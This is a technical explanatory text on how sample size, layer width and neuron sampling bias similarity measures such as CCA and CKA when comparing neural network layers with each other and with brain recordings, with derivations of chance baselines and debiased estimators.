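The theorem doesn't strictly cover SVCCA or PWCCA, because a linear map can change which directions SVCCA keeps and how PWCCA weights them. Both still fail at this width if the two tables being compared have full rank, because every canonical correlation is then 1, and so is any weighted average of them. SVCCA avoids this failure only if its trimming removes enough directions.

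### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a practical test. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, a layer in one should be most similar to the corresponding layer in the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and for each layer of each network picked the highest-scoring layer in every other network. Excluding the output layer left nine candidates, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

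They repeated the test on the encoders of ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers of the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). They recorded activations at four places within each sublayer, and the ranges below cover all four.

| Score | Correct matches, convolutional networks | Correct matches, Transformers |
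|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% | 85–91% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |

On the convolutional networks, the CCA scores did about as well as guessing or worse, and none of the other SVCCA cut-offs the team tried revealed the layer structure. On the Transformers, the CCA scores did about as well as CKA.

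The theorem can't explain the failure, because the team used the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, and every layer had fewer features than that. Differences in width are a more likely cause. If each channel at each position counts as a feature, the first two layers have 16,384 features each, and the last two convolutional layers have 2,304 each. Because the chance baseline rises with the width of the wider layer, one of these late layers would get an average squared correlation of about 0.05 by chance with its true counterpart, but about 0.33 with either of the first two layers. It is matched correctly only if its real similarity to the counterpart makes up that difference. In the Transformers, all the candidates have the same width, so their chance baselines are equal.

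The results of a later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), also fit this explanation. It tested whether similarity scores fall as two layers of one network get farther apart. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT, a language model whose layers all have the same width, almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 1.00. On ResNet18, an image network whose layers differ in size, its average correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.87 for CKA.

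### Which early findings depend on sample size

Chance could have contributed to the bottom-up pattern if positions were columns in the table, because early layers would then have the most columns and chance would inflate their scores most. If positions were rows, early layers would have the most rows and usually the fewest columns, so chance would inflate their scores least and work against the pattern.

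But the finding also holds without CCA. Morcos and colleagues saw the same order in LSTMs with cosine and Euclidean distance, which fit no weights and so can't overfit a small sample, although the results were noisier. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) found it with a measure based on CKA. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) reproduced the layer-freezing results with a different score. It selects a set of representative activations from each model and counts how many come from the same words in the same texts. Freeze Training also supports the finding, with evidence from the networks' accuracy instead of a similarity score.

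A layer that converges early hasn't necessarily learned its features first. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found that the first layer of a residual network can have a CKA of nearly 1 with its random starting state. Such a layer is close to its final representation from the beginning because it barely changes during training.

The finding that wider networks learn more similar representations also holds up. Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer of every network, whatever its width, so the similarity expected by chance was the same for all of them. This subsampling should, if anything, have made wide networks look less alike. Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA.

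The comparison of memorizing and generalizing networks also had plenty of data. The widest layers had 512 channels, and averaging over positions left one row per image. If the comparison used all 50,000 training images, two unrelated layers would have an average correlation of about 0.09. This would be the same for both groups, so chance can't explain why the networks in one group were more similar to each other than those in the other group.

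The claim that memorizing networks are no more similar to each other than to generalizing ones seems to depend on the score. Klabunde and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on photographs with different proportions of random labels, and tested whether each score could separate the groups at the last hidden layer. SVCCA and CKA both separated them perfectly, so by both measures even the memorizing networks were more similar to each other than to networks in other groups. PWCCA reached 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation.

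PWCCA scored only 0.27 on BERT in the same test, and the sample size is a plausible cause. The validation set had 872 sentences and BERT's layers are 768 wide, so even unrelated layers would have an average squared correlation of 0.88.

The early conclusion most at risk is Raghu and colleagues' finding that two convolutional networks with different starting weights were less similar in their middle layers than in their first and last layers. Chance can only have raised these scores, so it doesn't explain the low values, but it could have distorted the comparison between layers of different widths. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues could match the middle layers almost every time. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) got the same result on five ResNet-18 networks, with and without a correction for similarity already present in the inputs. Kornblith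 and colleagues also found that networks share some high-variance directions. These are far fewer than the layer's total number of directions, so an average over all directions can be low even when those few match well.

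## Centered kernel alignment between two unrelated random matrices

Linear CKA avoids CCA's overfitting because it compares the two tables as they are, without fitting any weights. It also remains well defined when a layer has more features than there are inputs, which is partly why Kornblith and colleagues preferred it. But unrelated layers still get a positive CKA, and if both vary equally in all directions, their score approaches one as they get wider.

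### A million small covariances

The numerator of CKA, ‖XᵀY‖², is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. Dividing it by (n − 1)² gives the sum of all the squared sample covariances between the two layers' features, or the cross-covariance energy. Gröger and colleagues calculate this energy for independent layers whose features are uncorrelated and have variance one.

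Take one column x from X and one column y from Y. Once its mean is subtracted, x has an expected squared length of n − 1. The entries of y are independent of x and have variance one, so the dot product of x and y averages zero, and its expected square is the expected squared length of x, n − 1. Dividing by (n − 1)² gives an expected squared covariance of 1/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ pairs of columns, so

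E[energy] = d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, the sample covariance between two unrelated features is typically about 0.03, and its square is about 0.001. Two layers of width 1,024 have more than a million pairs of features, so the squared covariances sum to about 1,025, even though the population value is zero.

CKA's denominator contains the same kind of sum for each layer compared with itself. A layer of width d has d variances, all close to one, and d(d − 1) covariances between different features, whose squares average 1/(n − 1). For normal data, the expected total is d(n + d)/(n − 1), or about 2,050 in the example. The score is therefore about 1,025/2,050 = 0.50. In general, for features of equal variance,

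CKA ≈ √(d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)))

and this is d/(n + d) when the layers have the same width. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers get these scores:

| Width of both layers | Mean squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 0.89 |

CKA gets worse gradually as the layers widen, rather than failing at a particular width. It approaches one only when both layers are wide. If one layer has 1,024 features and the other keeps growing, the score levels off at √½, or about 0.71.

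### Each input compared with itself

Xiong and colleagues traced the bias in CKA to the diagonals of the Gram matrices K and L, where the entries are much larger than elsewhere. The numerator of CKA is the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all i and j. When the features have variance one, a diagonal entry of K is about d, the width of the layer, while an off-diagonal entry is typically about √d in size and can have either sign. For a layer of width 1,024, these sizes are about 1,024 and 32.

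When the layers are unrelated, the off-diagonal products are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel, but the diagonal products are all positive and add up. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, split the usual estimator into these two parts and point out that the diagonal part shrinks as 1/n, so it is absent from the population value.

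For unrelated layers, the diagonal entries of the two Gram matrices contribute all but a fraction 1/n of the expected numerator. The rest comes from the off-diagonal entries. Subtracting the column means makes these entries slightly negative in both matrices, by about d/n on average, so the products of corresponding entries are slightly positive on average.

Layers that really are similar also get inflated scores. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that share part of their signal, so that the population CKA is some fixed value c below one. They prove that if n stays fixed and the width grows, the sample CKA tends to one whatever c is. At finite widths, the score in their example is close to

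b + (1 − b)c, where b = d/(n + d)

If c is 0.25 and n and d are both 1,024, the score is about 0.63. If d is 8,192 instead, the score is about 0.92. The inflation also shrinks the differences between scores. With d at 8,192, two pairs of layers with true values of 0.2 and 0.4 would score 0.91 and 0.93.

### Why width alone doesn't determine the baseline

The formula d/(n + d) rarely applies to real features because they are correlated and differ in variance. The permutation mean, which is the average score over all shuffles of one layer's inputs, has an exact formula that requires no assumption about how the activations are distributed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof.

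Shuffle the inputs of Y. Each diagonal entry of L is equally likely to land in any of the n diagonal positions, so the expected value in each is tr(L)/n. Because the columns have mean zero, all the entries of L sum to zero. The off-diagonal entries therefore sum to −tr(L), and each off-diagonal position has an expected value of −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)). The diagonal entries of K sum to tr(K), and the others to −tr(K). Multiplying and adding gives

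E[tr(KL)] = tr(K)tr(L)/n + tr(K)tr(L)/(n(n − 1)) = tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1)

Shuffling doesn't change ‖K‖ or ‖L‖. The ratio tr(K)/‖K‖ is the square root of the effective dimension, PR, so

E[CKA] = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

Here PR is the effective dimension measured on the same n inputs. A researcher can calculate this baseline from the two Gram matrices without shuffling.

For noise with equal variances, the two formulas agree. On 1,024 inputs, a layer of 1,024 independent features has a measured effective dimension of only about 512, because small samples lead to underestimates of effective dimension. The baseline is then 512/1,023, or 0.50. For two layers that each have a measured effective dimension of 20, the baseline is 20/1,023, or about 0.02, whether the layers are 512 or 8,192 features wide.

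The language models that Quemy measured show how little width may matter. Suppose that their final layers had the same effective dimensions on a new set of 1,024 inputs, and compare each with an unrelated layer of the same effective dimension:

| Final layer | Width | Effective dimension | Chance baseline of CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 0.02 |
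| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 0.11 |
| Noise with equal variances | 1,024 | 512 | 0.50 |

The narrowest of the three models has the highest baseline. Gröger and colleagues describe the baseline as growing with d/n, which is correct for the equal-variance features in their derivation. For trained networks, how the baseline changes from one model to the next depends on how the effective dimension changes.

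Even a modest effective dimension can produce a high baseline when the sample is small. A layer with a true effective dimension of 113 would have a baseline of about 0.53 on 100 inputs. With the 50,000 images that Kornblith and colleagues used, even an effective dimension of 1,000 would give a baseline of only about 0.02, so chance can explain little of CKA's success at matching layers in their experiment.

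Preprocessing can change the baseline too. Rescaling every feature to unit variance may spread the variance over more directions and raise the effective dimension. Full whitening makes the columns of the sample exactly uncorrelated with equal variance, which raises the effective dimension to the number of independent columns. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA between two whitened layers of equal width is the mean squared canonical correlation. The permutation formula then gives d/(n − 1), the same baseline as for CCA.

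The formula also applies to nonlinear versions of CKA, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs. One common choice, the RBF kernel, gives two inputs a high similarity only if the distance between them is small compared with a chosen bandwidth. As the bandwidth shrinks, each input becomes similar only to itself, so the effective dimension approaches its maximum of n − 1 and the baseline approaches one.

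### How much the score varies by chance

Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, averages over all rotations of one representation relative to the other instead of over shuffles. The mean comes out the same, and the variance is

Var(CKA) = 2(n − 1 − PR_X)(n − 1 − PR_Y) / ((n − 2)(n − 1)²(n + 1))

For two layers of noise with n = d = 1,024, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.0007. The spurious score of 0.50 is therefore highly repeatable, as the average canonical correlation was, but even a slight real similarity would be easy to distinguish from this baseline. With an effective dimension of 20, the baseline is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.0014.

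Chance scores also tend to be skewed toward high values, so a test whose cut-off assumes a normal distribution rejects the null hypothesis too often. Bavaud gives exact formulas for the skewness and kurtosis and uses them to correct the cut-off.

The variance falls to zero when either layer has an effective dimension of n − 1. All the inputs are then equally far apart in that layer. Its CKA with any other layer, related or not, is √(PR/(n − 1)), where PR is the other layer's effective dimension. CCA fails in a similar way on wide layers, but CKA does so only if the wide layer also spreads its variance evenly over every available direction.

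### A problem that several fields found

Statisticians knew about this bias from the RV coefficient long before anyone applied CKA to neural networks. Yves Escoufier introduced the coefficient, an older equivalent of CKA, in the early 1970s. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, describe its use in ecology, neuroscience and food science, where researchers might compare tasters' descriptions of a set of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines. They credit Kazi-Aoual and colleagues (1995) with the formula for the coefficient's mean under permutation.

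That work was mainly about testing for a relationship. Josse and Holmes report that tests based on the large-sample distribution of RV are accurate only with more than about 300 samples, so permutation tests are a better choice when there are fewer. However, a valid test doesn't make the score itself easier to interpret. Two pairs of tables can both show significant relationships even when most of the gap between their scores comes from differences in their baselines.

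In 2009 Smilde and colleagues, who worked on high-dimensional biological data, proposed a modified RV coefficient that sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. They also derived an approximation for the ordinary RV between random matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reproduces it. For tables of equal width, the approximation is d/(n + d + 1), almost exactly the value found above. When Smilde and colleagues increased the correlation between two simulated tables, the ordinary RV rose from 0.85 to 0.99 and the modified RV from about 0 to 1.

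Mayer and colleagues showed in 2011 that some bias remained in the modified RV, partly because centering shifts the off-diagonal entries slightly downward. For two unrelated, centered tables of equal width, the modified RV averages roughly d/(n² + d). This is 0.001 when n and d are both 1,024, but about 0.2 for 20 samples and 100 features. Smilde and colleagues simulated tables of the latter size and found values around zero, as theory predicts if the column means are not subtracted.

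Mayer and colleagues' own version starts from the covariances instead. It standardizes the features, so that the numerator of RV is a sum of squared correlations, and replaces each r² with

1 − (1 − r²)(n − 1)/(n − 2)

For unrelated features, r² averages 1/(n − 1) and the adjusted value averages zero, so the correction removes the chance contribution of each pair of features separately. In simulations, the corrected coefficient was closer to the population value than the modified RV was.

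Machine learning researchers arrived at a similar correction through work on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between two sets of variables that Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. For linear features, its usual estimate is the cross-covariance energy. Song and colleagues, who wanted to use HSIC to select features, published an unbiased estimator in 2007. Josse and Holmes remark that the literature on kernel measures such as HSIC seems to have overlooked the work on RV, even though the two have much in common.

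The bias appeared again when people began to compare neural networks with CKA. According to Murphy and colleagues, Thompson and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that standard CKA between unrelated matrices tends toward one as the ratio of features to samples rises. Kornblith and colleagues added debiased CKA to an updated edition of their paper, using a more numerically stable form of Song and colleagues' estimator. Murphy and colleagues confirmed with random matrices that debiased CKA and the modified RV stay near zero when standard CKA does not.

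### The unbiased estimator

Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. Song and colleagues' estimator is

HSIC_u(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) − (2/(n − 2)) · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

It needs at least four inputs. The parts do the following:

- **tr(K̃L̃)** multiplies the similarity of two different inputs in one layer by their similarity in the other, and adds this up over all pairs. It is the numerator of the modified RV.
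- **1ᵀK̃L̃1** multiplies each input's total similarity to the other inputs in one layer by the same total in the other layer. Subtracting it removes the agreement that arises because some inputs are similar to everything in both layers.
- **(1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)** is the product of the two layers' overall totals. Adding it back is necessary because the second term subtracts the overall average similarity twice.
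- **n(n − 3)** turns the sum into an average.

The second and third terms perform the centering. Ordinary centering of uncentered Gram matrices gives the same three terms, but with the diagonals included and with divisors of n and n² instead of n − 2 and (n − 1)(n − 2). Even with the diagonals removed, the second and third sums include products in which the same input appears twice. The new divisors make these products cancel exactly across the three terms, so the result is an average over combinations of different inputs only. Subtracting the column means beforehand does not change the result.

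Debiased CKA uses this estimator in all three places:

debiased CKA = HSIC_u(K, L) / √(HSIC_u(K, K) · HSIC_u(L, L))

In the example of two layers with a population CKA of 0.25, the estimate based on the off-diagonal entries of the two Gram matrices stays close to 0.25 at any width, because those entries have a correlation of about 0.25 however many features there are.

### What scores near zero look like

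Shi and colleagues describe debiased CKA geometrically. They set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and adjust the other entries so that every row sums to zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting matrices, treated as vectors, so it can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Shi and colleagues prove that over all shuffles of the inputs, the mean of debiased CKA is exactly zero and its variance is

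2 / (n(n − 3))

Counting dimensions explains the number. A symmetric n × n matrix with a zero diagonal has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, and requiring each row to sum to zero removes n of them. That leaves n(n − 3)/2 dimensions. The average squared cosine between two random directions is one over the number of dimensions. Shuffles can't produce every direction in this space, but the proof shows that they give the same average.

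The spread thus depends only on the number of inputs, not on width or effective dimension. The standard deviation is about 0.08 for 20 inputs, 0.014 for 100 and 0.0014 for 1,024.

When each layer varies along essentially one direction, the distribution of debiased CKA between unrelated layers has a long upper tail. Ordinary CKA is then close to the squared correlation between two variables, and debiased CKA is roughly that squared correlation minus 1/n. To be significant at the 1% level, a score must be about four standard deviations above zero, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. The final layer of GPT-2 small comes close to varying along a single direction, so its cut-off should come from the permutation null.

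Ordinary CKA can't be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, but debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated layers, so some of its scores must be negative. A score of −0.001 on 1,024 inputs is well within the range expected by chance and doesn't mean that the layers are opposites. Rounding negative scores up to zero before averaging would bring back some of the bias. For normally distributed scores, it would raise the average for unrelated layers from zero to about 0.4 standard deviations.

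### Why the ratio is still slightly biased

A ratio can still be biased when its numerator and both terms in its denominator are unbiased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the true product under the square root is 100, and our estimate of it is 80 half the time and 120 the other half. The estimates average 100, but one over their square root averages 0.1015 instead of 0.1, which makes the score about 1.5% too high on average. In practice, the numerator is computed from the same inputs as the denominator and varies with it, so the error can go in either direction.

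This doesn't contradict the exact zero for unrelated layers. Shuffling changes only the numerator, so the denominator is constant and the average stays at zero. Identical layers always score one, so there is no bias in that case either. Bias can arise only between these two cases, and Xiong and colleagues proved that no other estimator would be entirely free of it.

Chun and colleagues show that averaging N independent estimates of each of the three terms in CKA before taking the ratio reduces this bias in proportion to 1/N. The bias seems to be small even without averaging. In simulations with a known answer, the researchers compared CKA calculated from single estimates of the terms with CKA calculated from averages of 500 independent estimates of each. The results were almost the same, except for one of the estimators when there were very few neurons.

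### Large data sets in small batches

Gram matrices grow with the square of the number of inputs, so computing CKA between many layers on a large data set can exhaust a computer's memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith dealt with this in 2021, in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, by dividing the inputs into small batches. They calculate the three unbiased terms on each batch, add them up over the batches, and take the ratio only at the end:

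minibatch CKA = Σ HSIC_u(K_b, L_b) / √(Σ HSIC_u(K_b, K_b) · Σ HSIC_u(L_b, L_b))

Each sum runs over the batches b, and K_b and L_b are the Gram matrices for one batch.

This works because HSIC_u averages to the correct value at any batch size, whereas ordinary CKA does not. For two unrelated layers of 1,024 independent features, ordinary CKA is 0.50 on 1,024 inputs but 0.80 on a batch of 256. Averaging over four or four hundred such batches would still give 0.80.

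Batching reduces precision somewhat because inputs in different batches are never compared with each other. For unrelated layers, splitting the same inputs into k batches multiplies the standard deviation by roughly √k. With 1,024 inputs in four batches, the standard deviation rises from about 0.0014 to 0.0028, still far smaller than the bias that the unbiased terms remove.

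## Image networks compared with brain recordings

Visual neuroscientists often show the same pictures to an image network and to a person or animal, then compare each layer's activations with the recorded brain activity. They want to know which networks and layers represent images the way a given brain area does.

Time with a subject is limited, so brain recordings usually cover hundreds or a few thousand pictures, sometimes fewer than the number of measured features. Having so few pictures makes ordinary CKA too high, as happens with any two datasets that have more features than samples. The instruments also record only a tiny fraction of an area's neurons, which makes both ordinary and debiased CKA too low.

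### Too few pictures

Murphy and colleagues studied the first error, starting with random matrices. They kept one matrix at 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and increased the other from 10 columns to 250,000. The approximation of Smilde and colleagues gives an ordinary CKA of about 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. Debiased CKA and the modified RV stayed near zero over the whole range.

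The team then used THINGS, a public collection of object pictures with two kinds of matching brain recordings. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head. The fMRI data came from three people and covered 720 object categories. The MEG data covered 1,854 categories, and the team used data from three of the four participants and from the 39 sensors over the back of the head. For both kinds of recording, they used one picture per category.

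They compared these recordings with ResNet18 and CORnet-S, two networks trained on ImageNet. The designers of CORnet-S modeled its blocks on successive stages of the visual system. They ran each comparison in three versions: with the rows of the two tables matched, with the rows of the brain data shuffled, and with the brain data replaced by random numbers.

Ordinary CKA gave high scores for matched, shuffled and random data. For fMRI, the matched data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data, and for MEG the two scores were equal. Debiased CKA fell to zero on the shuffled and random data. It was slightly positive for matched fMRI data and showed no similarity for matched MEG data.

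Without the shuffled control, ordinary CKA would also have been misleading about layers. Its scores rose from early to late layers in both networks, whether the recordings were matched or shuffled. Earlier research had found that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. Murphy and colleagues recovered this pattern only with debiased CKA.

They suggest that ordinary CKA partly reflects general structure in brain data, such as a typical fMRI response to any picture. The exact permutation mean offers a simpler explanation because it rises with the measured effective dimension of each table. A layer with a higher effective dimension therefore scores higher with any recording. Because voxels are correlated, real recordings have a lower effective dimension than independent noise of the same size. This difference would explain why shuffled recordings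 and random numbers got different scores, even if the brain and the network share no response.

The random control's CKA depends on the number of voxels. V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, had 112. For a layer with a measured effective dimension of 50 on the 720 pictures, independent noise with 997 columns would get an ordinary CKA of about 0.20, and noise with 112 columns would get about 0.10. A researcher could mistake that gap for evidence that the layer works more like V1 than like the face area.

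In a further test, the team shuffled a growing share of the rows. The scores between V1 and the first three layers of ResNet18 fell gradually. Scores for the left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, didn't change, because they showed no similarity to begin with. The V1 scores should fall steeply at first, because only pairs of pictures that both stay in place contribute to the score on average. Shuffling half the pictures should therefore leave about a quarter of the original score.

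Noise in the recordings is a better explanation for the low debiased fMRI scores than the use of only 720 pictures, which Murphy and colleagues think might be the cause. Noise adds to the brain data's variance without adding anything that the network shares. The number of pictures seems an unlikely cause because debiased CKA has almost no bias from it, so more pictures would make the scores more precise but not higher on average. With 720 pictures, the standard deviation by chance is about 0.002, so even a score of 0.02 would be strong evidence of some relationship, though part of that relationship may be similarity already present in the pictures. Noise may also be why the MEG data showed nothing, and the team expects that preprocessing with a better signal-to-noise ratio would help there.

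Some researchers train networks to raise their CKA with brain data. Murphy and colleagues cite one such study, which reported that the resulting networks were more robust and better aligned with human behavior. They note that the study does not specify that it used the debiased version of CKA. This matters because a network can raise its ordinary CKA by spreading its variance over more directions, even if it does not become more like the brain.

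### Too few neurons

Debiased CKA leaves out products that compare a picture with itself, but Chun and colleagues point out that it keeps products that compare a neuron with itself. These appear only in the denominator, because the numerator always compares a neuron from one population with a neuron from the other.

The size of the error follows from counting pairs. Suppose we record Q neurons, each with variance one, from a very large population with effective dimension γ. The normalizing term for this population should be the average squared covariance between two of its neurons, which is 1/γ. Our recording has Q² ordered pairs. In Q of them a neuron is paired with itself, and each of these contributes 1 instead of 1/γ. The average over all the pairs is therefore

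[Q + Q(Q − 1)/γ] / Q² = (1/γ) · (1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

The numerator is correct on average, so for two recorded populations

debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

If we know one of the populations completely, its factor drops out. Two perfectly aligned populations, which should score 1, would get these scores:

| Neurons recorded | γ = 10, both sampled | γ = 10, one sampled | γ = 100, both sampled | γ = 100, one sampled |
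|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The number of pictures does not appear in the formula, so showing more of them won't fix the problem. If γ is much larger than Q, the score can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the populations are identical.

Chun and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. The stimuli were random vectors with d independent components, and each neuron responded with a random weighted sum of them. The weights for both populations came from the same distribution, so the true CKA was 1. The simulated scores followed the formula, which gives a debiased CKA of about 0.40 for d = 300 and 200 neurons from each population.

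Murphy and colleagues recommended debiased CKA for comparing brain areas with different numbers of features because it stays at zero for random matrices of any width. Their results don't fully support this recommendation, because an error that shrinks every score by a constant factor would leave a score of zero unchanged. When the true similarity is positive, debiased CKA still depends on how many neurons the researcher recorded.

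### Correcting for both

The remedy is to remove the self-pairs of neurons from the denominator. Let HSIC_u be the unbiased estimator that debiased CKA uses, and let K_α be the Gram matrix computed from neuron α alone. Chun and colleagues write their estimator as a long sum over picture and neuron indices, but it simplifies to

H(X, X) = [HSIC_u(K, K) − Σ_α HSIC_u(K_α, K_α)] / (Q(Q − 1))

This is an unbiased estimate of the average squared covariance between two different neurons. With Q₁ and Q₂ neurons recorded from the two populations,

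corrected CKA = [HSIC_u(K, L) / (Q₁Q₂)] / √(H(X, X) · H(Y, Y))

If both tables come from the same neurons, as when researchers compare responses to two presentations of the same pictures, the numerator also contains self-pairs and needs the same subtraction.

The correction also keeps noise that is independent across neurons from lowering the score on average, because such noise adds to each neuron's variance but not to the covariance between different neurons. Noise shared by many neurons still lowers the score. The correction also makes scores less stable. With very few neurons, the estimated terms in the denominator can be near zero or negative, so a single score can be far above one or impossible to compute.

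Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 20,000 THINGS pictures. The electrodes, 1,046 in one animal and 960 in the other, covered V1 and two later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose neurons respond to whole objects. Each electrode measured the combined spiking of the neurons around it, so a "neuron" in these tests is an electrode.

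The team first compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same area of the same animal. The true similarity should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and rose with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score stayed close to 1 even with very few electrodes. This is the most convincing test on real data because the correct answer is known in advance.

The second test compared the same area in the two animals, using 2,000 pictures. Corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT, and it barely depended on the number of electrodes. With this many pictures, ordinary and debiased CKA gave almost the same scores, but both changed a lot with the number of electrodes. The correction assumes that the electrodes are a random sample of the area. But an electrode array sits in one place, and neurons in different parts of V1 respond to different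 parts of the visual field. Some of the difference between the two animals could therefore come from where the arrays were placed.

The similarity between the two monkeys provides a benchmark for the networks. Chun and colleagues compared all three areas with ResNet18 and CORnet-S on 1,000 pictures. Every version of CKA matched V1 to early layers and IT to late ones. Relative to the benchmark, the networks were about equally close to all three areas. Their best score was lower for IT than for V1, but the similarity between the monkeys fell by about the same factor.

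The three versions of CKA gave similar results for V1 but differed widely for V4 and IT, where the uncorrected scores were still rising when the team used every available electrode. Relying on debiased CKA would therefore understate the networks' similarity to the brain, especially to these later areas.

Chun and colleagues also compared responses to the same 100 pictures across 30 trials. Corrected CKA between trials was much higher for V1 and V4 than for IT, and they conclude that responses in IT vary more from trial to trial. Since the correction removes independent noise, the low values for IT would have to come from fluctuations that many electrodes share.

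The last application compared the responses of the same electrodes to two categories of object. A low score means that the area represents the two categories differently. In V1, corrected CKA was near 1 for every pair of categories, as expected of an area that responds to simple features such as edges. Debiased CKA was much lower and would have suggested that V1 already separates objects by category. In IT, corrected CKA was near 1 for pairs of artificial objects but lower for pairs of natural ones.

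### Scattered eigenvectors

In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung keep the set of pictures fixed and ask how the Gram matrix changes when it is computed from only a sample of the neurons.

A Gram matrix has eigenvectors, which are patterns of activity across the pictures, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the variance it carries. If λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for the brain, and μₐ and wₐ are those for the network, then

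CKA = Σᵢ Σₐ λᵢ μₐ ⟨uᵢ, wₐ⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σₐ μₐ²)

With few neurons, the strongest eigenvectors stay close to their true directions, but each weak one becomes a mixture of many true eigenvectors. These mixtures overlap less with the network's eigenvectors, so the score falls.

In the simplest case, one eigenvalue, ℓ, is larger than the others, which all equal 1. With P pictures and N neurons, random matrix theory gives a threshold for ℓ of 1 + √(P/N), which is 3 for 200 pictures and 50 neurons. Below the threshold, the sample eigenvector has almost no overlap with the true one. In this example, the squared overlap is about 0.66 at ℓ = 10. CCA can detect a shared direction only above a similar threshold.

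For CKA, the scattered eigenvectors and the self-paired neurons describe the same loss. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the numerator is correct on average, so a researcher could correct only the denominator. They prefer to estimate the eigenvectors because this gives a more complete description and SVCCA depends directly on the eigenvector overlaps.

A conference abstract of *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* compares the same layer from two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights, treating one of them as a brain recording. With the number of neurons fixed, CKA fell further below its true value as the number of pictures increased from 50 to 500. The paper's analysis also explains this surprising result.

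Using more pictures raises the measured effective dimension, and a perfectly aligned network's score then falls further short of 1. Suppose a population has an effective dimension of 100 and we record 100 of its neurons. With 50 pictures, the measured effective dimension would be about 33, and a perfectly aligned network would score 0.87. With 500 pictures, the measured dimension would be about 83 and the score about 0.74.

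To recover the true score, Kang and colleagues use three steps:

1. Assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, meaning that the i-th is proportional to i raised to some negative power, and find the power that best explains the eigenvalues in the sample.
2. Use random matrix theory to calculate a matrix Q. Its entry (i, j) is the expected squared overlap between the i-th sample eigenvector and the j-th true one.
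3. Let M be the matrix of measured squared overlaps between the brain's eigenvectors and the network's. Find the matrix M̃ with entries between 0 and 1 that makes QM̃ as close as possible to M, and compute the score from M̃.

Simply inverting Q works only if there are far more neurons than pictures, because otherwise the weak eigenvectors lose too much information. Only the first few overlaps can be recovered, but CKA depends mostly on those. In a simulation with two identical populations, the method gave scores close to the correct value of 1 with only about 20 neurons.

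### When sampling changes the ranking

Researchers who compare networks with a brain area often care more about how the networks rank than about their scores. Kang and colleagues built an example in which neuron sampling reverses the ranking. One simulated network shares the brain's three strongest eigenvectors, and the other shares the next three. With all neurons included, the second network has the higher SVCCA score. With 30 neurons and 200 pictures, the first network scores higher because sampling scatters the weaker eigenvectors more.

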